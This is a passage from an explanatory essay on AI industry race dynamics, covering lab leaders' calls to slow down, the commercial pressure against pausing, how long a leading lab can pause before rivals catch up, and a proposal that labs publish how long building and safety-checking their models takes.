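In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the AI industry must slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise, Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

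Rosenbacke and colleagues describe why agreement has not been enough. Each company can slow only itself, and one that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. They also point to the money behind the race, on which investors expect a return. By one estimate they cite, Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026.

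Earlier promises have weakened under this pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility and argues that Anthropic has more influence on the rest of the industry if it stays at the frontier.

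A company that is ahead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. If its closest rival is six months behind at the normal pace, the company can pause for up to six months before the rival catches up. If AI triples everyone's pace, the rival would close the same gap in two months. The leading company can therefore pause longest before the speed-up begins, when it also has the least evidence that a pause is needed.

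Rivals could all slow down more if they agreed to do so together. Such agreements are difficult because each side has to know that the other is keeping its word, but rivals have managed this before. In 1987, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Data centers are easier for inspectors to find than research ideas, so an agreement would probably have to limit computing power or large training runs.

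Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a smaller first step that a company can take alone, which is to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Suppose the research company finishes a new model every two months, but its safety team needs three months to check each one and can check only one at a time. After a year it has built six models and checked four. It can then hire more people to check, or build more slowly. If it does neither, its assistants will soon be running on models that nobody has finished checking. The window model will then no longer apply, because it depends on the company knowing what its controls have to withstand.
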